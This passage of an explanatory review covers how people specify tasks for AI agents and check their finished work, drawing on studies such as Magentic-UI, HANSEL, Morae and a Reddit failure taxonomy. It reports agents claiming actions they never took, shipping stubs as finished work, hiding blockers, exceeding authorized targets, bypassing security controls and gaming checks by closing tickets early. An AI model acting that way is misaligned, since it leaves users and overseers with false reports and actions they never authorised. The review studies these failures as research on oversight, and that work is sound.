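One remedy is to show users how the system understood them. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tried this with spreadsheets and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A user typed a request, and the system turned it into code, ran the code and added the result to the spreadsheet. It then translated the code back into short English steps, which the user could edit and submit as a new request. Liu and colleagues called this grounded abstraction matching because the steps use the user's own task to show the level of detail at which the system works.

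In one task, people had to find out how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The system sometimes counted the games New Orleans had hosted instead, which gave a plausible number. But the first step read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and one participant saw the mistake immediately.

The experiment compared this system with one that gave general advice, such as breaking the task into steps and stating what kind of result to expect. Twelve people used each system for three tasks while thinking aloud, and everyone finished every task. Those who saw the restatements took about 33 minutes on average and the others about 28, but the difference could be due to chance, and thinking aloud makes such times unreliable. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many requests they made or how demanding they found the work.

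The two groups did differ in how they recovered from mistakes. People who saw the restatements moved on to the next part of the problem 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group, apparently because they could tell when an answer was partly right. Seven of the twelve also said they had learned wording that worked. One described learning "what it wants me to say", a phrase that became the paper's title.

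A restatement helps with both gulfs because it shows users what the system did and gives them wording for their next request. It also meets one of Hutchins and colleagues' requirements for direct engagement, that users can reuse something the system has shown in their next command. But when Liu and colleagues fed the restatements back into the system, they got the same result only about 85 per cent of the time.

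Codex is long out of date, and a current model would probably not confuse winning a game with hosting it. But the method doesn't depend on a weak model. Its main limitation is that the restatement came after the code had run. This was harmless in a spreadsheet where the code could only add results, but the owner of the Downloads folder needs to read "delete these files permanently" before the agent deletes them.

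### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent could instead ask about what the user left out, but in tests from 2026 most agents seldom did. In Wen and colleagues' study, the two agents trained specifically for research asked for clarification in at most 2 per cent of runs on the vaguest questions, while GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18 per cent. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the incomplete tasks with three of the four harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth.

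Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what makes an agent ask a question. They gave agents 69 routine jobs on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code, and worded each job in 32 ways. Agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time when the instruction named the exact target, and 8.6 per cent of the time when the target was vaguest.

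Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the purpose became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggested that when the target is missing, an agent can list the branches and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing so specific to ask about. The same reasoning may explain why missing limits are so troublesome. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered every question the agents asked, the success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the limits were missing.

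Pochampally tested whether models that choose to ask the user when judging a scenario also ask when carrying out the task. In the first part of *DelegationBench*, ten models read a scenario and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a thumbnail, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In another part, the models received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question of any kind.

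The two parts differed in several ways, and Pochampally says the results don't show which difference mattered. When judging, the models read the proposed action and saw asking permission listed as an option, but they saw neither when acting. A model choosing its own action might also have moved the thumbnail to the Trash, which would have given it less reason to ask. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, since the models used the tool from the original scenario in 60 to 84 per cent of the tasks.

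It is also hard to say how often a model should ask. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and they agreed only moderately about when the model should act. When the user had not requested the proposed action, the models almost always declined to take it, but about half of the students' votes were for acting. A model that asks less often than another is therefore not always worse.

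### When a question is worth the interruption

Questions take time, and an agent that asked all five about the Downloads folder would be tiresome. A simple rule, with invented numbers, shows which ones matter. Suppose the agent's guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L* minutes, and answering a question takes *q* minutes. Asking saves time on average if:

p × L > q

If answering the agent's question takes the user half a minute and restoring a file from the Trash takes two minutes, the agent should ask only if its guess is wrong more than one time in four. If the agent would delete the file permanently and the user would need three hours to recreate it, the agent should ask if its guess is wrong more than one time in 360.

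By this rule, an agent should ask much more readily when it could do lasting damage. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread through a shared system and been impossible to undo (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5 per cent). In *DelegationBench*, models judging a proposed action chose to act less often when it was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that models can recognize a risk when someone points to the action and still overlook it while working.

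Developers can train agents to ask for clarification. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained this way asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks, extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they bring in information the agent can't use.

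### New gulfs or an old distance?

Jim Hollan, who co-wrote the 1985 paper, returned to the subject four decades later. In *Making Abstraction Concrete*, Min, Hollan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 457 papers on interactive systems and proposed a gulf of abstraction. By an abstraction they meant a way of organizing information. A photo album, for example, can treat its contents as a collection sorted by date or treat each picture as a grid of pixels. The gulf is the mismatch between the user's abstraction and the system's.

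The mismatch is an overshoot when the system works at a higher level than the user needs, as when a summary is so short that the user has to go back to the original documents. It is an undershoot when the system works at a lower level than the user needs, as when a skilled user of a drawing program has to repeat the same brush strokes for every object.

Adding this gulf changes the original two. Min and colleagues moved the stages of forming an intention and evaluating the result into the gulf of abstraction and left the other four in place:

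| Norman's stage | Distance it crosses in the 1985 theory | Gulf in the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Semantic | Abstraction |
| Specifying the action | Articulatory | Execution |
| Executing the action | Neither | Execution |
| Perceiving the state | Neither | Evaluation |
| Interpreting the state | Articulatory | Evaluation |
| Evaluating the result | Semantic | Abstraction |

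The two stages that moved are exactly the ones that cross a semantic distance, so the new gulf combines the semantic parts of both old gulfs. Min and colleagues acknowledged that semantic distance corresponds to the new gulf. This is good evidence that the gap is an old one. In the 1985 theory, the user had to supply whatever the system didn't. A request to clean up a folder, which can be carried out in 48 ways, leaves the same kind of gap, but now the agent fills it by guessing.

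The case for a new gulf starts from the definition of semantic distance, which depends on what an interface language can express. English can easily express the difference between moving a file to the Trash and deleting it permanently, so if the user in the Downloads folder example didn't specify which they wanted, the cause wasn't a limit of the language. People using a limited command language often discover that they can't express what they want, whereas people using English may leave out a detail like this without noticing.

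Language models also respond less predictably than older software. The vi expert could stop thinking about "dw" because it always deleted a word. Min and colleagues described a language model as a moving target because it has no fixed level of abstraction for users to learn.

Subramonyam and colleagues also gave a different argument for the intentionality gap. Better feedback, they said, can narrow the gulf of evaluation but can't help a user who never formed a clear intention. This difference is real, but it predates language models, since Kirsh had the same problem with his scanned picture in 1997.

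On balance, most of the gap between a plain request and the right action is still semantic distance, but an agent can now cross it for the user without the user knowing it was there. An unformed goal is a separate problem that needs a different remedy. The owner of the Downloads folder can answer at once if an agent asks whether to delete a file permanently. But someone who has never given a toast may have no idea what a good one would be like, and would probably learn more from seeing two different drafts than from being asked.

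## How well do people check an agent's finished work?

A person using an agent to order a Hawaiian pizza decided to add garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The user read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in the first of its three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The system shows the user a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, actions, reasons and screenshots.

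In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The agent had to order the pizza, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end | Typical problem |
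|---|---|---|---|
| Order a pizza | 9 | 1 | The log didn't match the cart |
| List the tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Compare aquarium prices | 12 | 10 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. In some of these, people noticed the error but couldn't fix it, so the gulf of execution remained after they had crossed the gulf of evaluation. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching. Both asked for residents' prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

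Other users had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. Several checked an answer only if it seemed unlikely. Checking this way would catch a $900 ticket, but an estimated price is usually close enough to the real one to look normal.

### What counts as a right answer

One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Three noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and each wanted a different calculation. Five added items to their pizza orders after seeing the menu. Like Kirsh with his scanned picture, they worked out part of what they wanted by seeing what was available.

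The error counts are partly a matter of judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the standard whenever a user changed the request, and accepted the agent's default choices unless the user had asked for something else. A stricter rule would have counted more errors.

The defaults could also be inconsistent. The agent regularly assumed that its user lived in Washington when looking up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it regularly assumed that the user lived elsewhere. The same family could get a resident's price from one website and a visitor's price from the other. Both prices were real, so checking either one against its website would have confirmed it.

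### Three summaries of the same work

Participants found the traces wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave a short written explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. It left out the order of events.

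In the second study, twelve people, eight of them from the first, used these displays to judge answers the agent had already produced. They could call an answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, the researchers accepted this third response as correct. Participants could consult the original trace throughout.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
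|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column of results works out to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder errors.

People took over two minutes longer with the specification than with the others, and they turned to the original trace more often. Some found it hard to see how the agent had got from the request to the answer. This difficulty may have helped by sending people back to the details, much as O'Hara and Payne's awkward interfaces made people plan their moves in the 8-puzzle. The researchers suggested testing this.

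### Why a sensible plan is persuasive

Six of the twelve people in the second study said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

This is a natural way to judge someone's work, and it sometimes succeeded. One participant correctly rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. But a plan can be sensible even if the agent carries it out badly. An agent that opens the right page but reads the wrong row would have almost the same flowchart as one that reads the right row. If most wrong answers come with a sensible plan, seeing a sensible plan gives little reason to believe the answer.

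The presence of evidence also persuaded people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria" they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. The specification had an advantage because it marked what the agent couldn't find. One participant thought the other two displays conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

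### Faster, surer and no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the original trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted.

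Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each task. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
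| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers described these differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. When people caught an error, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. The typical spread in their times was about 62 seconds, which gives *g* = −0.65. Across all tasks, people were only about 12 seconds faster with the new display.

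Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent (*g* = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. Both came from people accepting right answers they had rejected before, while the number of wrong answers they caught stayed the same.

The largest effect was that people who missed an error were more confident with the new display (*g* = 0.85). With the original trace, they had felt much surer about the right answers they accepted than about the wrong ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, they felt about equally sure of both.

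The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers made the new display by hand, based on the agent's account, so users saw a tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," and could not check whether the search had been complete. The student looking for the cheapest apartment in Detroit would have the same difficulty.

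### How much can twelve people show?

The effect on speed probably lies between a large saving of time and a slight loss (*g* from −1.54 to 0.12). The effect on misplaced confidence probably lies between almost none and a very large one (0.01 to 1.88). These ranges may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every judgement as independent, although each person made several.

Catching 13 of 24 wrong answers is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. The rate depends on the tasks, and the researchers preferred ones that people couldn't confirm from a single screenshot. Everyone in the study knew their job was to look for errors. Many participants redid the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

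All the participants worked for a technology firm and had used agents before. They may have known better than most people where agents go wrong, or they may have been more inclined to trust them. We can't tell which from the study, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates for the public. It better supports the more modest conclusion that experienced people can miss wrong answers even when they are looking for them and have the whole trace. A 2025 case study by Virk and Liu, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, provides some support from outside the firm. Business users in that study often missed critical flaws in an AI's data analysis, even after a warning that the AI made mistakes.

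### The failures people know about

Researchers can count the errors people miss in laboratory tasks because the answers are known, but usually nobody is there to count them in everyday use. Mittal and colleagues therefore studied users' complaints, collecting 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers wanted to find failures in how agents carried out delegated work, so they left out complaints that an agent couldn't solve a problem. They drew up initial categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to look for missing ones in larger samples, which added six. The finished taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. The model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 posts.

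| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Most common type, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Acting on things outside the task (7.5%) |
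| Behaving badly in conversation | 6.8% | Sounding surer than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Giving out the names of a restaurant's customers |
| Passing a test but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Closing support tickets before customers confirmed a fix |

The model's labels matched the researchers' own about 95 per cent of the time on 95 posts, but the model missed about a third of the failures. A larger problem is that people post about what annoys or alarms them, so, as the researchers said, these shares don't measure how common each failure is. Their survey of 73 experienced users supports this, because the shares had practically no relation to how many of those users had experienced each failure (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order).

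Memory was not a much better guide to agents' failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example. After reading short scenarios describing failures, the same people said they had experienced about half of the ones they rated. Thirteen of the 16 who read about an agent that flattered or apologized too much said they had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned this before reading the scenarios.

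People can't report a failure they never noticed, either in a survey or on Reddit. In the survey, more people had experienced the failures that respondents thought were easier to notice. Only 1 person in 14 had known an agent to expose information, and 5 in 17 had known one to bypass a security control. A survey can't show whether these failures are rare or users seldom find out about them.

People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with it. But the survey included only people who used agents often, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a bad failure.

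### Good work that people still object to

The students who used OpenClaw in the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues trusted the agent least when it sent the email to a professor, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other four tasks. One student thought it risky to let the agent send the email unchecked but added that "it did a good job". The researchers concluded that users were often willing to tolerate imperfect output, but not unauthorized actions that they couldn't undo or that other people could see.

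The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is much stronger than for the first. All 20 students objected to the unconfirmed email, but they had little imperfect output to tolerate, since they rated the agent's success at 4.3 or higher on the other four tasks. The email had the lowest rating, 3.70, so its quality may have reduced their trust along with the lack of confirmation. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with an agent designed to send emails without showing them to the student first.

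The students' wish to check the results themselves varied little between tasks, from 3.15 to 3.80, and the differences could be due to chance. Their wish for the agent to ask first rose sharply for the email, so the two wishes seem to be separate. A user can check a schedule after the agent has written it and change it if necessary, but can't change an email already sent to a professor.

Some unwelcome actions don't affect the result, so people can't detect them by checking it. For example, when the agent searched a folder for a tuition deadline, several students were concerned that it had read financial documents unrelated to the question.

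People who used OpenClaw on their own computers had similar complaints about supervising it. Of the 73,093 Reddit posts in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, 1,914 were about the work of supervising the agent. The agent had supported what the poster cared about in only 29.4 per cent of those. The share was below half for every concern the study covered, including cost, reliability and access.

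One of the researchers also read 240 excerpts closely. Users described runs that had finished without doing the work, so they stopped treating completion as evidence of success and went back to checking the work themselves. One complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub", meaning a placeholder instead of working code. Other users were content to set a rule in advance, such as "nothing sends without a human", or to look over the outcome afterwards. They resented questions that interrupted a run, especially about steps they had already approved.

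According to the study, checking before or after a run "cost nothing", but a check that feels effortless may be very superficial, and we can't tell from the posts whether these checks caught anything. In the experiment with the redesigned display, people spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones.

### The agent's account of its own work

The person who ordered garlic puffs could have opened the cart and seen that the item was missing, but relied on the agent's log. Reports of actions that never happened were the fourth most common of the 23 types of failure that Mittal and colleagues identified. Asked how they would respond in the longer term, people tended to say they would do more manual checking after failures in this group. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant made a habit of reading the actual code changes "rather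 than trusting the agent's summary".

An agent can also mislead its user by leaving something out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the models' safety document, covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

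Omissions are harder to check than false statements. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a team's expenses from five spreadsheets, and one of them is missing. If the agent reports that it used all five, the user can look in the folder and find only four. If it gives only a total, the figures behind it may all be correct, and nothing in the answer suggests that a spreadsheet is missing, so the user has to remember that there should be five.

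OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because the developer can add the instructions once for all Codex users, but people who use the same models through other software may not have them. The models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor did. An agent's conduct can therefore improve while its reports become less complete in some situations, so a user who sees fewer bad actions has no particular reason to trust the summary more.

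### What changes when agents make fewer mistakes?

Agents seem to be overstepping less. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In another OpenAI test, which used difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized targets 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

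Fewer errors are good for the user but make checking less rewarding. With the original trace, people in the third Magentic-UI study caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 right ones. If those rates stayed the same as agents improved, 1,000 checked answers would turn out as follows:

| Wrong answers from the agent | Caught | Missed | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
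|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 271 | 229 | 42 | 13% |
| 100 | 54 | 46 | 75 | 58% |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 82 | 88% |

In the last row, the user accepts only nine of the twenty wrong answers, which is a great improvement. But nearly nine out of ten of the answers they reject are right. After enough false alarms, a sensible person might stop checking and accept all twenty wrong answers.

The rates would probably change. People might become less suspicious of a reliable agent and reject fewer right answers, but they might then miss more wrong ones. The rate of mistaken rejections also comes from just two judgements, and people made no mistaken rejections with the redesigned display. If that difference is real, it could be the display's most useful effect, since avoiding mistaken rejections matters more as agents improve.

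The length of the work pushes the other way, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error that the agent doesn't repair. A run of 20 steps then has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

If a later agent makes only a quarter as many errors per step but its user gives it jobs of 200 steps, the chance is 39 per cent:

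1 − 0.9975^200 = 0.39

These numbers are invented, and real agents often notice and correct their own mistakes. The example shows only that an agent can become more reliable at each step while more of its finished jobs contain an error.

Newer agents can take less time over the same task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. If runs are getting longer, it is more likely because people are handing over bigger jobs.

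The Reddit complaints fit this explanation. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reported failures, while complaints about wasted resources and about runs that stopped too early or went on too long made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggested that as agents got better at following instructions, people gave them larger and more complex tasks. Part of the change is arithmetic, since the shares add up to 100 per cent and a fall in one raises the combined share of the others.

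Longer jobs also affect when people check the work. In the first Magentic-UI study, most participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back later. They would then have to work out what had happened from the trace. One of them had already found this difficult in an hour-long session: "If I don't check it immediately, it's hard for me to go back."

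## Can a better view of the agent's work close the gulf of evaluation?

Someone who comes back to a finished run has to find the parts of the trace that bear on the answer among many that don't. For *HANSEL*, two researchers went through 96 recorded runs by agents using websites and marked every step a person would need to trace how the agent reached its answer. They counted searches, filters and the facts behind the answer, but not failed attempts, blocked pages or scrolling. On average, a run had 12.26 steps, and the researchers marked only 3.09 of them.

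The runs came from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025 that got about 40 per cent of answers right on the tests the researchers drew from. Current agents may waste fewer steps, but people also give them longer jobs, so the proportion could be quite different now.

### Pages instead of a log

The paper presents a system, also called HANSEL, that shows the user the web pages behind the agent's answer and lets them interact with those pages. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the trace, and picks out the pages that support the answer. The system then opens each page in a small browser, repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters until the page looks as it did to the agent, and highlights the important parts in red.

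In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. It correctly set the student filter and sorted the results by price. With HANSEL, a user who notices "Highland Park" in the search box can replace it with "Detroit" and see the listings the agent should have found.

This restores inter-referential output, which the trace lacks. Changing the words "Highland Park" in a log would not affect the search, just as changing a name on the old printed list of files would not rename the file. On the live page, the location is part of the agent's output, and the user can change it to give the next command.

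HANSEL also shortens both distances in the gulf of evaluation. The articulatory distance is shorter because the page shows the filter that a click turned on, whereas a log might record the click as "click(index=24)". The semantic distance is shorter because the student wants to know whether anything is cheaper, and a list sorted by price comes much closer to answering that than a list of the agent's actions.

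HANSEL's selection of pages is good but not perfect. Of the pages it chose, 80.2 per cent were ones the researchers had marked as evidence (precision), and it found 86.3 per cent of the pages they had marked (recall). Across the 96 runs, it included 45 unnecessary pages and missed 29 that it should have included. The missing pages matter more because the agent could have gone wrong on one of them, while an unnecessary page only wastes a little time.

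HANSEL is also limited to pages the agent visited. If the agent never opened the right website, the user won't see it, although a lack of evidence can be a warning. In one run, the agent answered a question about bars near a museum from what it already knew, so no page supported the answer. Live pages may also have changed since the agent saw them, and repeating an agent's clicks works better for reconstructing a search than for reconstructing a purchase.

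### Less work, but how many more errors found?

In a test of HANSEL, fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's recorded answers, half of which were wrong. They had five minutes per task to accept the answer or correct it. They used HANSEL for four tasks, and for the other four they used a chat display with links to the pages the agent had visited. Both displays included the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

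| | Chat display with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with the right answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Ended with the right answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time to reach a right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort to reach a right answer, out of 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and effort are convincing, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = .29). People with the chat display often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. They reached only 2 of their 42 right answers without leaving the display, compared with 23 of 46 for people using HANSEL. So HANSEL seems mainly to have saved people from doing the task again.

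Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. The redesigned Magentic-UI display had made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted, and HANSEL may pose a similar risk, though its confidence figures combine right and wrong answers. In interviews, some participants said they had mostly checked that the agent took the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether it did them correctly. The researchers suggested marking uncertain steps or making people inspect particular evidence before they accept an answer.

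Participants also knew they were supposed to submit correct answers, and a researcher was present throughout, so they probably checked more carefully than they would at home.

### Pausing at a choice

Some problems are hard to see in the finished work, however well a system displays it. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, a basket containing a bottle at the lowest price looks right even if two other flavours cost the same and one of those has better ratings.

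In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an agent to use for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 of their requests but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request was incomplete or matched several options, and the agent chose without asking. When interviewed afterward about a few of their tasks, the participants had almost never realized that there was a choice.

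Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such choices. At each step, its language model checks whether the user has a decision to make and whether the agent has collected enough information for it. In the sparkling water task, Morae sorts the products by price before it pauses, then lists the flavours and ratings with buttons for choosing one. The pause lets the user add a preference missing from their request, which shortens the semantic distance in the gulf of execution. It also leaves less to check afterwards, because the user already knows the options.

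Deciding when to pause is difficult. In a test on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae's precision was 59.7 per cent and its recall 69.8 per cent. At those rates, a user would get about 1.7 pauses for each useful one, and Morae would miss about three in ten of the choices it should pause for. Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, had similar precision but lower recall (59.1 per cent). Morae succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that needed a pause (65.6 against 50.8 per cent), but less often on tasks that didn't (44.8 against 55.5 per cent).

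Ten other blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the simpler agent that Peng and colleagues extended to make Morae. Tasks took 129 seconds on average with Morae, 87 with Operator and 56 with TaxyAI. But people completed more tasks with Morae and made more choices that matched their preferences, and all ten preferred it.

The pauses can't fully explain this. Operator showed its work as pictures streamed from a remote computer, which made the results hard to check with a screen reader. Morae ran in the user's own browser and announced its actions with sounds. For these users, Operator had a long articulatory distance in the gulf of evaluation whether or not it paused.

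### Agreeing on a plan

*Magentic-UI* lets people check the agent's plan before it acts (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The agent lists its steps in plain language, and the user can edit them and must accept them before the agent starts. If someone asks for a charger for their Surface laptop, the agent might plan to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells the charger can change that step.

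Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of such help with a simulated user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 per cent of 162 questions correctly alone and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user, although it asked for help on only 10 per cent of them. The gain is large for so few requests, but the simulated user had notes on how to solve each problem and supplied the final answer itself on 18 per cent of the questions. Someone who delegates a question because they don't know how to answer it couldn't help as much.

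In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested the effects of user involvement with 248 participants. An agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows the share of tasks that ended correctly.

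| | Agent acts without approval | Person approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | 54% | 53% |
| **Person can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

These averages don't differ significantly, partly because involvement helped with some tasks and hurt others. In a currency task, the agent's plan put two exchanges into one step, but the system could take only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. Nobody could get this task right without editing the plan, while 10 to 13 per cent did with editing. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92 per cent to about 79.

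Approving the agent's actions helped most on the task of planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5 to about 22 per cent, so most people still didn't end up with the right trip, even with the chance to correct the agent.

Contrary to what He and colleagues expected, involvement did not make people better judges of the agent. Asked whether a plan would lead to the right outcome, participants in every group answered correctly about half the time. They trusted nearly every plan, so they were right 75 to 97 per cent of the time on the three tasks where the agent's original plan was good, but only 3 to 27 per cent of the time on the three where it was flawed. One participant wrote that they left most plans alone because "they looked fine". More involved participants also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

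The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the rule of one action per step made the currency mistake unusually hard to notice. Unlike Magentic-UI's users, participants also couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. A current agent would write better plans, but that might not make planning together more useful, because in this experiment editing did the most harm when the plan was already good.

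### Does involvement defeat the purpose?

One person who ordered pizza with Magentic-UI told Mozannar and colleagues that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeated the purpose of having an agent. *HANSEL* makes the same objection to designs that need attention throughout a run, since people delegate tedious work so they can stop attending to it. The results from He and colleagues strengthen the objection, because their participants worked harder without reliably benefiting.

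Designers can respond by involving people less often. Magentic-UI always asks for approval before an action that its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before scrolling. A language model decides whether to ask about actions in between, such as clicking a button. Participants in a twelve-person study wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them thought the agent shouldn't have asked before adding something to a shopping basket. Some said the approvals made them more comfortable leaving the agent to work in the background. Still, only five said they would like to use the system frequently.

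Peng and colleagues proposed scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, with a threshold that depends on the user and the action. One of their participants was happy to let the agent carry on but thought other blind users might want more pauses. He and colleagues suggested that the agent first simulate the whole task, so the user could see the likely result before deciding whether to get involved. That would work only if the simulation matched what happened later.

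There may be no single right amount of user involvement. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, imagine a designer who is building a coffee-ordering agent and can't tell whether it should ask questions often or just send a summary at the end. The answer probably depends on which mistakes the user could still find and fix later. A user can correct the wrong city on a listings page after the run, so watching for that mistake would waste time. An email to a professor needs approval before it is sent because nobody can take it back. A choice between flavours is less serious, but if the agent doesn't mention it, the user may not know they had a choice.

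### When a machine does the checking

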